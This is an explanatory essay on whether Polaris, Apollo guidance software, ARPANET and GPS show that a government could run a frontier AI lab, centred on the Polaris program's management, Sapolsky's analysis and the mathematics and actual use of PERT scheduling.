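# Government-Led Technology Successes as Precedents for Running a Frontier AI Lab: Polaris, Apollo Guidance Software, ARPANET and GPS

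## What the government-led programs were and what is claimed for them

Between the mid-1950s and the mid-1990s, the United States government funded and directed four technical programs that people still cite when they argue about whether a state can build difficult technology: the Polaris submarine missile, the guidance computer and software that steered the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, the ARPANET computer network, and the Global Positioning System (GPS). All four worked, and two spread far beyond their original users. The ARPANET was the forerunner of the internet, and a 2019 study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, cited by Weeden (2025), estimated that GPS had brought the United States more than $1.4 trillion in economic benefits.

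The usual explanation for these successes is that the programs had clear missions, small expert teams, protected budgets and close partnerships with contractors. This is plausible, and some of it comes from people who were there, but it may not be true. It is also unclear what exactly the government succeeded at, since "the government built it" is only a loose description of all four programs.

### The four programs

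Polaris was a nuclear-armed ballistic missile that a submarine could fire from underwater. The Navy wanted a deterrent that a surprise attack could not destroy, and in November 1955 it created the Special Projects Office to get a ballistic missile to sea. The office's first authorized staff was 45 officers and 45 civilians, according to Watson's *The Strategic Missile Submarine Force and APL's Role in Its Development*. Outside organizations did most of the building. Lockheed developed the missile, Aerojet its solid-fuel motors, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) its guidance system. The submarine USS George Washington fired two Polaris missiles from underwater on 20 July 1960 and left on the first armed patrol that November. By 1967 the Navy had 41 Polaris submarines.

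The Apollo guidance system worked out where the spacecraft was and steered it, including behind the Moon, where no radio signal from Earth could reach. NASA ordered it in 1961, three months after President Kennedy set the goal of a landing within the decade. NASA gave the job to MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory without competing bids because the rules barred a nonprofit from bidding against companies, according to MIT Technology Review's *Apollo's Rocket Scientists* (2009). "All the industrial people fussed and fussed and fussed," recalled Bob Chilton, the NASA engineer who had to justify the choice. The laboratory designed the computer, and Raytheon manufactured about 75 units between 1963 and 1969, according to *Apollo Guidance Computer Activities*. Nobody had expected the programming to be a large task, but by the late 1960s it occupied about 400 people at the laboratory and another 200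 programmers on subcontract.

The ARPANET linked computers at universities and research institutes so that people at one site could use the machines at another. It was sponsored by the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon founded in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and renamed DARPA in 1972. ARPA had no laboratories of its own. Its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which opened in 1962 under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, paid university groups to work on interactive computing. The office began to emphasize networking under Robert Taylor, who arrived in 1966, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). A private engineering firm, Bolt Beranek and Newman, built the network's switching computers, and researchers at the connected sites wrote much of the other software. The first four sites were connected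 by the end of 1969.

GPS lets a receiver calculate its position from the timing of satellite signals. The Defense Department approved it in 1973 to serve all the armed services and civilian users. The Air Force was in charge, with a Joint Program Office in El Segundo, California. The design drew on several earlier projects, which the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) traces to different kinds of institution: a university laboratory at Johns Hopkins, the Navy's research laboratory, and the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation, working with the Air Force. Rockwell built the first satellites. The Air Force launched the first of them in February 1978 and the first fully operational model eleven years later. By 1995 the constellation had 24 operational satellites.

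The four cases are not independent. The MIT laboratory won NASA's confidence partly through its guidance work on Polaris. Transit, the Johns Hopkins satellite system, began in 1958 as a way for Polaris submarines to correct their navigation errors, and it is a direct ancestor of GPS. Because a few institutions account for much of the record, it offers somewhat less evidence than four independent cases would.

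### What "government-led" means

In all of these programs, the state paid, set the goal and directed the work, while universities, nonprofit bodies and companies built most of the hardware and wrote most of the code. For example, the National Research Council lists five winners of the Collier Trophy, an American aeronautics prize, for GPS: two government bodies (the Joint Program Office and the Naval Research Laboratory) and three outside organizations (the Aerospace Corporation, Rockwell and IBM's federal division).

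The federal government did most of its research this way at the time. Federal spending on research and development came to $10.3 billion in 1962, and organizations outside the federal government administered 80 percent of it, according to GAO's *Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors* (1969). Kennedy's budget director, David Bell, reviewed the practice in the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report. Bell wanted the government to keep using contractors heavily, but also to have enough competence of its own that contractors' technical advice would not turn into the actual decision, as Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021) puts it. Officials were to decide what work to do, why, by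 when and at what cost, and then to judge whether it had gone as it should.

Four institutional terms recur in the history of these programs. A **program office** is the government team that sets the requirements, controls the budget and directs the contractors on one project. The GPS office in El Segundo, the Navstar Joint Program Office, is an example. Its founding document, *NAVSTAR Global Positioning System Program Management Plan* (1974), set out how the office would manage and buy the system and applied to every participating service and agency.

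A **systems integrator** is also needed to make the separately built parts work together. A missile that flies perfectly will still miss if the submarine's navigation gear gives it the wrong starting point. The integrator is often a prime contractor, a lead company that takes responsibility for all the others. Polaris had no prime contractor, which Watson calls amazing. The Special Projects Office did this job itself and brought in the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins to plan the tests of the whole weapon system.

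Under a **cost-reimbursement contract**, the government pays the actual cost of the work plus a fee, whereas a fixed-price contract sets the sum in advance. Robert Wertheim, a naval officer who joined the Polaris program's Special Projects Office in 1956 and later ran its successor, recalls in the Naval Submarine League's *The Development and Evolution of the FBM System* that the office could use "cost plus fixed fee" contracts, under which the contractor's fee does not grow with its costs. Cost-reimbursement contracts suit work that nobody knows how to price because it has never been done before. But they leave the taxpayer with the risk of an overrun and give the contractor little reason to economize, so the government needs people who can tell whether the hours were well spent.

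A **federally funded research center** is a laboratory or institute that a university or nonprofit company runs for the government under a long-term contract. Its scientists are private employees, not civil servants. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (1971) still used an older name, Federal Contract Research Centers. Lincoln Laboratory is one example. MIT created it at the Air Force's request to work on air defense, and it oversaw the construction of SAGE, a national network of radars and computers for tracking enemy bombers.

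### Funding, managing and operating

"The government can build technology" can mean that the state can fund promising people, manage a program that contractors build, or operate a laboratory itself, with scientists on its payroll and officials running the day-to-day work. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others, because each requires different skills. A funder needs good judgment about people and ideas. A manager must also be able to write a specification and notice when a contractor is in trouble, and an operator has to recruit and keep the engineers.

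IPTO mostly funded university research rather than managing it. The National Research Council describes a light touch, with multi-year contracts and little paperwork, and contrasts it with the close monitoring usual in defense research. IPTO moved closer to managing with the ARPANET, because it wanted a particular network and hired a firm to build the switches. The government clearly managed Polaris and GPS. Apollo guidance is harder to place. Eldon Hall, who led the design of the computer at MIT, persuaded NASA in the winter of 1962 to gamble on integrated circuits, which were then very new. He told MIT Technology Review that this took no great effort because NASA's managers were busy with earlier missions: "They didn't care. I could do what I wanted to do." On that decision, at least, NASA acted more like a trusting funder than a manager.

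The four programs offer the least evidence on whether the government can operate a lab itself. The best evidence among them comes from the Naval Research Laboratory, a true government laboratory, which showed that the atomic clocks GPS depends on could work in orbit. A fuller example comes from outside the four. Around 1950 the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement agency, was overseeing an order for commercial Univac computers that had run late, so it built its own machine, the SEAC. *Funding a Revolution* records that this was the first operational electronic stored-program computer in the country. Government employees could plainly do frontier work. Within a few years, though, the bureau was caught up in a political controversy over battery additives, its research funding shrank drastically, and it lost its place in computing. Bell also found government research capacity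 declining in 1962. He complained that the government's own research establishments were losing competence, partly because its contractors were competing for the same scarce talent, even as Polaris and Apollo were going well.

The difference between managing and operating matters now because several current proposals would put frontier AI labs, the organizations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, under state control. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public agencies modeled on the national laboratories, and cites the American record in spaceflight and telecommunications in support. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) proposes that the state take the AI companies without compensation, while Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government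 Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes government control altogether. Formal nationalization is not close, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, though federal involvement with the labs was already growing by mid-2026. A public agency that develops AI models would be operating a laboratory, whereas in the programs people remember from spaceflight and telecommunications, the government mostly managed contractors or funded universities.

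### The four conditions as a hypothesis

The usual explanation, which is somewhat vague, is that certain conditions caused the programs to succeed. It could be wrong because the conditions were absent, or because they were present but didn't cause the success, in which case programs without them would have done just as well.

A mission counts as clear here if an outsider could tell whether the program had met it, and Kennedy's goal easily meets that condition. Polaris meets it just as easily in the Navy's official account. Strategic Systems Programs, the present-day successor of the Special Projects Office, says the first director, Rear Admiral William Raborn, had five years to deliver a submarine missile, and the first patrol began two days before that deadline. In Watson's chronology, the mission changed, though it may have been clear at every moment. The office started out adapting the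 Army's liquid-fueled Jupiter missile for use on ships, got permission to build Polaris only in December 1956, and was working toward 1965 until Sputnik led the Pentagon to bring the date forward. IPTO fits the condition even less well, because ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, set it up to pursue fundamental problems in computing and ranked scientific merit above immediate military use.

Whether a program had a "small expert team" depends on whose staff one counts. The Special Projects Office was a small team of ninety, but the six hundred people writing Apollo software were too many to count as one. The condition is plausible only if it refers to the government's program office or, at ARPA, its program managers. These managers had wide discretion to choose and steer research projects, and usually needed only two approvals above their own.

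There is strong evidence that Polaris had a protected budget. In December 1955 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wrote of the new project, "If more money is needed, we will get it." After Sputnik, the cost of speeding up Polaris led the Navy to cancel a jet seaplane and two other missiles, so not every program can have this protection at once. *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky, 1972) describes the bureaucratic strategies that the program's supporters used to hold off outside interference. If they won their budget by skill, then it is partly a result of good management and not a separate cause of success. William Carritte, who spent more than forty years in the program, told Hernandez (2026), in *The Evolution of Strategic Systems Programs Across 70 years*, that Polaris was "very well supported and funded" but that its successor, Poseidon, had to compete with the Vietnam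 War and the space program. Poseidon still went to sea in 1971, which suggests that lavish support is not always necessary, though the comparison is weak because the office by then had a working missile to improve on.

Wertheim is the main source on the contractor partnership, which he considers absolutely central to the success of Polaris. He took part in the program and had every reason to be generous to old colleagues, but he does explain how the partnership helped. The office encouraged people to report bad news and did not punish them for it, so problems came to light early. Such closeness also carries a risk, because a program office that relies on its contractors for technical judgment can end up, as Bell warned, approving decisions that somebody else has made.

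Rival explanations for these successes have little to do with organization. Fear of the Soviet Union raised budgets and tolerance for risk across the government. Timing also helped. The physicist Edward Teller predicted a much lighter warhead in the summer of 1956, just when the Navy needed one, and the first commercial integrated circuits went on sale the year NASA ordered the Apollo computer. The National Research Council warns against concluding that management as such was the key even for ARPA, whose methods people admire most. A list of successes also cannot settle the question alone, because failed programs of the same decades may have had clear missions and generous budgets too, a problem known as survivorship bias.

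## How the Navy built the Polaris missile, 1955 to 1960

The Navy came late to ballistic missiles. In February 1955 a presidential panel under James Killian of MIT recommended a nuclear missile with a range of about 1,500 nautical miles, for use on land or on ships. President Eisenhower wanted to limit the Cold War's cost to the economy, so he allowed only four ballistic missile programs, all run by the Air Force and the Army. Many naval officers were happy to stay out. Aviators feared that missiles would take money from aircraft carriers, and engineers remembered a 1949 test in which the Navy set fire to a German V-2 rocket on a mock-up of a ship's deck. The damage was far worse than they had predicted.

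Admiral Arleigh Burke wanted the Navy to have a missile. Within a day of becoming head of the Navy in August 1955, he arranged a briefing on the idea, according to Watson's *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department*. The Air Force discouraged the Navy from joining its program, but the Army agreed to share Jupiter, its liquid-fueled missile. Permanent bureaus normally developed the Navy's weapons, and two of them, Aeronautics and Ordnance, fought for the lead in what a history published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calls a "tug of war."

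On 17 November 1955 the Secretary of the Navy created the Special Projects Office, which was outside the bureaus and reported directly to Burke. Burke picked William Raborn, an aviator, to run it because he thought a technical expert would be too narrow-minded. Burke also acted as the program's patron, protecting it from rivals and budget cuts. In a December 1955 letter, which Wertheim quotes in his memoir for the Naval Submarine League, Burke promised Raborn people as well as money and told him to report any difficulty at once, along with what he wanted Burke to do about it. Burke said that if the Navy Department could not remove an obstacle, he would go straight to the highest level. He admitted that this might disrupt many other programs.

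### From Jupiter to Polaris

Jupiter was a poor weapon for a ship. It stood 65 feet tall and weighed 110,000 pounds, and its liquid oxygen boiled away and needed pumps and plumbing to load. Raborn wanted a solid-fuel missile that would be ready at any moment, "like a cartridge in a gun," and in January 1956 his office asked Lockheed and Aerojet for ideas. Their design, Jupiter-S, used a cluster of solid rockets to lift the same heavy warhead, but at 162,000 pounds it weighed more than the original. A submarine could have carried only four and would have had to surface to fire them. Watson calls the concept impractical but credits it with convincing the Pentagon that solid-fuel research was worthwhile.

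The idea survived because Edward Teller predicted a much lighter warhead at a 1956 summer study on submarine warfare. A lighter warhead needs less propellant, which needs a smaller casing, so each pound cut from the warhead saves many more in the rest of the missile. Wertheim led the payload study, which cut the weight from 3,500 pounds to less than 850. After three months of studies, the office had a concept for a missile that weighed less than a quarter as much as Jupiter and could stand upright inside a submarine's hull. The designers considered submarines with as many as 128 missiles before settling on 16. A larger number would have been more cost-effective, but it would have made the submarine riskier to build and less flexible to operate.

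The Navy still had to get out of its partnership with the Army. In November 1956 Raborn told the Secretary of Defense that a small solid-fuel missile would save about $500 million. Two days later, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Navy voted with the Air Force against the Army's missile. The Secretary approved Polaris on 8 December.

Even then, the Navy had not agreed on what Polaris was for. In January 1957 Raborn presented it to the National Security Council mainly as a weapon for hitting military targets so that carrier aircraft could get through. The council wanted a deterrent, and the program received a lower funding priority than any other ballistic missile. That same month a group of civilian analysts attached to the Navy recommended that Polaris should threaten cities, above all Moscow, and that a shorter range and a smaller warhead would be enough for the first version. Burke adopted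 their study as Navy policy. Raborn disliked it on religious as well as professional grounds, and as late as June he was describing Polaris as support for carrier strikes.

*On the Subject of Systems and Project Management* (Prieto, 2023) puts a clearly defined and agreed outcome first among the reasons for Polaris's success. Prieto says every failing large program he has examined lacked one. Polaris had such an outcome only from 1957, and Burke had to impose it on the man in charge.

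### The technical problems and the shortened schedule

Solid fuel was the main technical worry. Aerojet added large amounts of powdered aluminum to its propellant, which increased thrust but made the exhaust hotter. The missile steered by rotating a metal ring, called a jetevator, into the exhaust of each nozzle. The heat could crack the rings, and particles of aluminum oxide could jam them. Large solid motors could also burn unstably, for reasons nobody understood well. Levering Smith, the office's technical director, later said that "we would be at a loss" if a motor had burned unstably during development.

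The submarine also had to launch the missile while submerged. Compressed air would push the missile out of its tube, and the motor would light once the missile was clear. In November 1957 the office fired mock-ups from a fixed underwater tube to show that a launch was feasible.

The missile's guidance system could only measure movement from a starting point, so any error in the submarine's own position became an error at the target. Gyroscopes held a small platform steady while instruments on it measured acceleration, and the system used these readings to work out how far the missile had traveled. The office accepted an accuracy of about four miles, meaning that half the missiles would land within that distance of the target. This was accurate enough to attack a city but not a hardened military base.

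The office did almost no research on another serious problem, communication with the submarines. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so the submarines trailed wire antennas just below the surface. This method already existed, and the Navy considered it rather unreliable. Burke wanted the crews to listen to ordinary news stations as well, to learn whether the Soviet Union had attacked.

By the summer of 1957 the office was planning two missiles. Polaris A would test the technology and serve as an interim weapon from January 1963, but it would have a range of only 1,200 nautical miles and could not be launched underwater. Polaris B, with underwater launch and the full 1,500-mile range, would follow in January 1965. The Navy had already moved the submarine's schedule up by two years, before Sputnik, because the office proposed adapting an attack submarine then under construction instead of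 designing a new one.

Sputnik went into orbit on 4 October 1957. Watson describes an accelerated plan that called for the interim missile by June 1961. By late November the office told officials it could have missiles at sea as early as October 1960, and in December the Secretary of Defense approved the faster program and tripled its funding. There was no time to finish Polaris B first, so the engineers modified the test missile, Polaris A, for underwater launch. It became the first weapon, under the name A1.

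Because of the shorter range, a submarine had to come closer to the Soviet coast and had less ocean to hide in. The A1 was also less reliable than the missile the Navy had planned for 1965, and its warhead was less powerful, Wertheim recalls. The A2, which was Polaris B under another name, went to sea in 1962 and made up for all these sacrifices. The A3 followed in 1964 with a range of 2,500 miles, and Britain bought it after the United States canceled Skybolt, an air-launched missile Britain had been counting on.

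Speed also led to waste. The office released designs to the factories long before testing was complete, and many of the tests went badly. It took six attempts to get a missile to fly out of sight, and only 5 of the first 17 flights went as planned. The staff joked that a "successful launch" was one in which the missile blew up after leaving the pad. Wertheim thinks the program would probably have been canceled at this point under later rules, but as far as he knows, nobody considered canceling it at the time.

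The first Polaris submarine, USS George Washington, began as an attack submarine called Scorpion, into which the shipbuilders inserted a 133-foot section for the missiles. It launched missiles while submerged on 20 July 1960 and left Charleston on its first patrol on 15 November, carrying 16 A1 missiles. The A2 had made its first successful flight five days earlier, travelling more than 1,400 miles, so the A1s on that patrol were already close to obsolete. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* describes a complete operational test of the A1 by another submarine, USS Ethan Allen, on 6 May 1962, almost eighteen months after that first patrol began.

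### Contractors, backups and Levering Smith

In his letter, Burke asked for the major contracts by 15 December 1955, less than two weeks after he wrote it, which left little time for a competition. Reputation and personal acquaintance mattered a good deal. For example, the office chose the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins because it was an independent university laboratory and had already fitted the Terrier antiaircraft missile into ships. Smith had also known its leaders since the war.

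The office was its own systems integrator, so it needed ways to check its contractors' work and settle disputes between them. A Steering Task Group weighed the trade-offs between the missile, the submarine and the other parts, and the office had the main characteristics of the whole system by March 1957. Its representatives worked at the contractors' plants. At Smith's request, Kirk Dahlstrom of the Applied Physics Laboratory led an independent analysis of the flight tests, so the office did not have to rely on Lockheed to explain why Lockheed's missiles had failed. The laboratory also lent Smith Richard Kershner, a senior engineer, as a half-time adviser. This outside help let the office judge technical advice without employing hundreds of specialists.

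The office also paid for backup designs in case the first ones failed. The best-documented example is the upper stage of the A2. In the fall of 1956 Raborn asked for an outside review of the program, and the Pentagon assembled a panel under Alexander Kossiakoff of the Applied Physics Laboratory. In July 1957 the panel reported that Polaris A was on track but Polaris B was doubtful. To reach 1,500 miles with heavy steel casings, the missile would need a better propellant than any that existed, and an unforeseen danger in that propellant might not show up until late in testing. The panel recommended a backup program on a competing family of propellants.

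The Hercules Powder Company took up this work at the Allegany Ballistics Laboratory, a Navy-owned plant it ran. Hercules combined its own propellant with a light fiberglass casing, while Kershner and a colleague invented a rotating nozzle that steered the missile with less loss of thrust than a jetevator. The office began supporting this alternative in June 1958 and adopted it in early 1959. For the lower stage, it kept the proven A1 design and lengthened it by 30 inches, because it did not want too many radical changes at once. A program with a tight budget would have struggled to pay for the second design, and without that design the A2 would probably have fallen short of its intended range.

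At the end of the Second World War, Smith headed the Bureau of Ordnance's research on rocket propellants. When the Allegany laboratory faced closure, he persuaded Hercules to run it for the Navy, and thirteen years later he was buying a missile stage from it. He joined the Special Projects Office in May 1956 to lead its work on propulsion, became technical director in July 1957, and directed the office from 1965 to 1977. Winkler, a historian at the Naval Historical Foundation, notes that Smith and Raborn both started out as gunnery officers on the battleship Texas.

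The office had a small expert team, but the Navy had spent many years developing those experts. Watson says the office recruited the best engineers from the Bureau of Ordnance, one of the two bureaus Burke had kept the program separate from. An office set up the same way but without an older institution to recruit from might have done much worse.

### Sapolsky's explanation

Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist, gave the best-known explanation of the program's success in his 1972 book. He describes four bureaucratic strategies: differentiation, co-optation, moderation and managerial innovation.

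**Differentiation** means persuading others that a program offers something its competitors do not. The Navy badly needed to do this because early estimates put the cost of a submarine-based force at four times that of an equivalent force on land. Its advocates argued that submarines would draw Soviet attacks away from American soil and would survive to strike back. They also presented the missile's poor accuracy as an advantage, arguing that because it could not destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, it was no use for a surprise attack and gave the Soviet Union less reason to strike first. In 1949 naval officers had condemned the Air Force's bombers as immoral because they would kill civilians, but with Polaris the Navy presented the same threat to cities as a way of preventing war.

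**Co-optation** means bringing possible critics and useful outsiders into a program so that they have a stake in it. For example, the panel that conducted Kossiakoff's review could have seriously damaged Polaris, but its chairman's laboratory went on to help create the backup program the panel recommended, and eventually built a division around Polaris. Early plans also allowed for Polaris tubes on aircraft carriers and cruisers, which reassured skeptical Navy officers who feared that submarines would take over the nuclear mission.

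**Moderation** means giving up some immediate gains to keep long-term support. Polaris advocates said a force meant only for retaliation could be limited in size and would leave money for the rest of the fleet. They did not try to match the Air Force's ambition to destroy Soviet weapons. The Navy was less restrained when it calculated how many submarines it needed, because it counted every potential Soviet target, including those the Air Force already covered.

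**Managerial innovation** means adopting new management methods that make an organization look unusually competent, so that its overseers leave it alone. The office had a management center, weekly program reviews and, most famously, PERT, a computerized scheduling method. In Sapolsky's view, the system's value depended on whether outsiders believed in it. Laufer and Russell (2014) quote his conclusion that it did not matter whether the system's parts "functioned or even existed."

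Sapolsky gives political skill a large but limited role. It won the office funds and priority and kept auditors and comptrollers out of its way, but engineers still had to solve the propellant problem. The office also did not create the fear of Soviet missiles or the general agreement that the United States should build its own. Political skill mattered most in 1956 and early 1957, when that agreement existed but few people outside the Navy thought the Navy should have a missile. The country would have had ballistic missiles without Raborn and Burke, but it might well not have had Polaris.

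Urgency and money explain much more of what happened after October 1957. The launch of Sputnik that month led the government to triple the program's funds. Polaris was well placed to benefit because the Pentagon had already raised its priority in May and the office had started adapting a submarine in June. Burke's political judgment was also imperfect. He thought a missile would protect the Navy's share of the defense budget, but much of the early cost came out of the Navy's existing funds.

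It is hard to test how much the four strategies contributed, because rival programs also played politics. The Army, for example, fought for Jupiter but lost control of it. After a program succeeds, it is also easy to mistake luck, such as the timing of Teller's prediction, for political skill. Davies and Hobday, whom Laufer and Russell also quote, prefer a simpler explanation and credit "inspired leadership, good management and a shared spirit of commitment." The Polaris staff were committed, working Saturdays and many Sundays, but this explanation is too general to show why Polaris did better than other programs with hardworking staffs.

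Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, argues that researchers on project management mostly ignored Sapolsky's book in the forty years after it appeared. He accepts Sapolsky's finding that PERT never played the part in Polaris that people generally claim for it. But he thinks planning techniques can still give separate groups something to coordinate around, win trust and legitimacy from outsiders, and help people treat an uncertain future as predictable. He also wants the field to rely less on textbooks and more on detailed case studies like Sapolsky's.

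## PERT scheduling and what it did for Polaris

PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, is a way to estimate when a large project will finish if nobody knows exactly how long its parts will take. The Special Projects Office began developing it with Lockheed and the consulting firm Booz Allen & Hamilton on 27 January 1958, a month after the Pentagon approved the faster Polaris schedule.

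The Navy Special Projects Office already had a management center with wall charts that it updated every week. The PERT team described the charts' flaws in the office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958). Many milestones used vague words such as "evaluate" or "test," so it was hard to say when anyone had reached them. Contractors did not always track the same milestones as the office. The charts rated each subsystem as in "good shape" or with a "minor weakness," but they did not show which tasks depended on which, so a small slip that would later delay something important could go unnoticed.

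### How the method works

PERT starts with a diagram of the project. Each circle is an event, a recognizable moment such as the delivery of a motor. Each arrow between two events is a task that takes time. A task can start only when the event before it has occurred, and an event occurs only when every task leading to it is complete.

For each task, the planners ask an engineer who will do or supervise the work for three estimates. The optimistic time, *a*, is one that the engineer has practically no hope of beating. The most likely time is *m*. The pessimistic time, *b*, is one that perhaps one similar task in a hundred would need. Two formulas turn these estimates into an average and a measure of uncertainty:

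expected time = (a + 4m + b) / 6

variance = ((b − a) / 6)²

A task with estimates of 4, 6 and 14 weeks has an expected time of (4 + 24 + 14) / 6 = 7 weeks and a variance of (10 / 6)², or about 2.8. The expected time is a week longer than the engineer's best guess of six because the task could run over by much more than it could finish early.

The formulas are partly guesswork, because the team had no data on how long such tasks really took. It assumed that task times follow a beta distribution, a curve with one peak between two fixed ends, and admitted choosing that curve by intuition. It also assumed that the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is a sixth of the distance between the ends. Finding the exact average would then have meant solving a cubic equation for every task, so the team used a simpler approximation, which it planned to adjust as experience accumulated.

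Here is a small invented project, with times in weeks:

| Task | Must follow | a | m | b | Expected time | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the motor | – | 4 | 6 | 14 | 7 | 2.78 |
| Build and test the motor | Motor design | 6 | 9 | 18 | 10 | 4.00 |
| Build the guidance unit | – | 8 | 11 | 20 | 12 | 4.00 |
| Assemble and fly the missile | Motor test and guidance unit | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.11 |

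The motor should be ready in week 17 and the guidance unit in week 12. Assembly needs both, so it starts in week 17 and the missile flies in week 20. The two motor tasks and the assembly form the **critical path**, the longest chain of tasks through the network. A delay anywhere on this path delays the flight. The guidance unit has five weeks of slack, meaning it can run five weeks late without changing the expected flight date.

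To find the chance of meeting a deadline, planners add up the variances along the critical path. Here they total 6.89, so the standard deviation is about 2.6 weeks. The sum of many uncertain times roughly follows a normal distribution, so planners can look up the probability in a standard table. A deadline of week 22 is 0.76 standard deviations after the expected date, so the chance of meeting it is about 78 percent. For week 18, the chance is 22 percent.

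In the Navy's example, the last event had an expected date of week 92 and a variance of 38, but it was scheduled for week 82, a date it had a 5 percent chance of meeting. Managers could then add resources, accept lower performance or choose a later date. If they chose a later date, the team suggested one with a 25 to 50 percent chance of being met. It moved the example to week 90, which would still probably be missed.

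### Why the dates are too hopeful

PERT calculates each event's date from only the longest path leading to it, which makes its dates too early. Suppose the guidance unit also had an expected time of 17 weeks. The motor and the guidance unit would each have about a 50 percent chance of being ready by week 17. If their delays are independent, both will be ready by then only 25 percent of the time. PERT would still give a 50 percent chance of flying by week 20, although the real chance would be close to one in four. With ten such paths, the chance that all of them finish on time is less than one in a thousand.

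The error is smaller when the paths share tasks, because they then tend to run late together. It almost disappears when the shorter path has plenty of slack. With its original 12-week estimate, for example, the guidance unit has less than a 1 percent chance of running past week 17. But projects on tight schedules, whose managers most need a reliable date, are likely to have many paths of nearly the same length.

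The PERT team knew about this. It calculated that two parallel tasks, each expected to take a year, with a standard deviation of a month, would take about twelve and a half months on average to both finish, while PERT gives twelve. It guessed, very roughly, that its Polaris dates might be a couple of months too early. It kept the shortcut because a better calculation was hard to do on the computers it wanted to use, and because a single critical path showed managers where to look.

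The pessimistic estimate also made forecasts more optimistic because it left out "acts of God." The team counted a research project's failure as an act of God if every expert had expected the project to succeed. The forecasts therefore could not allow for such surprises, which are common in the development of new weapons.

Mathematicians soon studied these errors in detail, beginning with MacCrimmon and Ryavec's *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964). Much later, *PERT Completion Times Revisited* checked simple examples from two textbooks by computer simulation and found errors large enough to raise serious doubts about whether PERT's estimates of project length are useful at all.

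### Who used PERT on Polaris

PERT covered only part of Polaris at first. By July 1958 the team had drawn a broad network for the missile and a more detailed one, with 160 events, for its propulsion. It had drawn both somewhat hastily, and the contractors' managers had not confirmed the time estimates. The team thought the whole weapon system might need 5,000 events.

The team hoped to combine everything into one network eventually, but apparently did not. *Study of Methods for Evaluation of the PERT/Cost Management System* (1964), written for the Air Force by the nonprofit research company MITRE, describes separate Navy networks for each contractor, with the office's staff joining the results by hand. Hayya's *PERT and Procurement Policy* (1966) claims that when the Pentagon adopted PERT to control its programs, nobody had yet used it to manage a large system with many contracts, which would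 mean that Polaris had not done so either.

Sapolsky's best evidence comes from interviews. None of the contractors' executives he asked about the original PERT system had used its data. According to passages Laufer and Russell quote, many executives thought the office's technical officers and engineers used it. The technical officers denied this and pointed to the program evaluators. The evaluators pointed to the office's representatives at the contractors' plants, who said, "No, it must have been someone else."

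Many of the people who had to supply the data disliked doing so. *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation* (Chao, 2026) quotes Peter Morris, a historian of project management, as saying that contractors resented having to give pessimistic dates. Both they and the office's staff disliked having their figures processed outside their control, because they might not like the result. Even Gordon Pehrson, the head of the program's planning staff, called PERT "cumbersome" in a 1974 interview. According to Sapolsky, the technical managers stopped formally resisting when they realized Raborn wanted "the facade, not the substance."

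The facade was useful because the office had to deal with comptrollers, auditors and Congress, who could not easily judge a rocket motor but could be impressed by a modern-looking management system. Raborn's office promoted PERT as "the first management tool of the nuclear and computer age." Morris, as quoted by Laufer and Russell, says press coverage of PERT in 1960 almost matched coverage of the first Polaris launch. The office also produced a color film about PERT, *Breakthrough*. The archive Periscope Film says it is about using PERT to develop the submarines and missiles two years ahead of schedule. Sapolsky credits the reputation that kept outsiders away to "whirling computers, brightly colored charts, and fast talking public relations officers."

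### The case for PERT

Booz Allen tells a very different story. In its account, members of the office met one of the company's analysts, Bill Pocock, for dinner at a Washington hotel in 1957. They faced a tight deadline and an estimated quarter of a million components. As they described the work step by step, Pocock sketched it on the tablecloth until he could see a line of key tasks running from start to finish. If the Navy concentrated on those tasks, it could meet its deadline. The company has an obvious interest in this story, and it calls the office "newly formed" when it was about two years old. Even if the account is accurate, it covers only where the idea came from and doesn't establish whether anyone used it afterward.

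Chao, a student writing in a project management journal, argues that PERT sped up Polaris by making the schedule visible to everyone, and that it gave the office and its contractors a common language for discussing uncertainty. She cites a reported saving of 20 to 25 percent in development time and a 1963 Navy publication that called PERT effective.

Neither is strong evidence of PERT's effect. A comparison with the original schedule cannot separate that effect from those of the extra money, the adapted attack submarine and the decision to accept a shorter-range missile, all of which the Special Projects Office had begun planning around before the PERT project started. The office itself issued the 1963 publication, and according to Sapolsky it deliberately cultivated the myth of PERT's power.

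There are better reasons to think PERT was of some use. In its first study of propulsion, in March 1958, the team forecast one event for late January 1959. By July the office and the contractor had taken "remedial action" that the team thought had changed this forecast. The team's network may have prompted the action, though the team did not say so. One participant in PMI's *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management*, a conversation among people who had worked with the method, had heard that PERT was valuable for controlling subcontractors on Polaris. This is hearsay, though it comes from someone who knew the industry. Hayya found that the basic version of PERT was generally useful for solving scheduling problems at other aerospace firms.

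Drawing a PERT network can also help people who never look at the computer's output. An engineer who has to list every step before a test may discover that nobody has ordered a part. Sapolsky's interviews show that people did not use PERT's data, but they are weaker evidence on whether drawing the networks helped. Engwall suggests that planning tools give separate groups something to coordinate around, which would explain how PERT could help without producing accurate dates.

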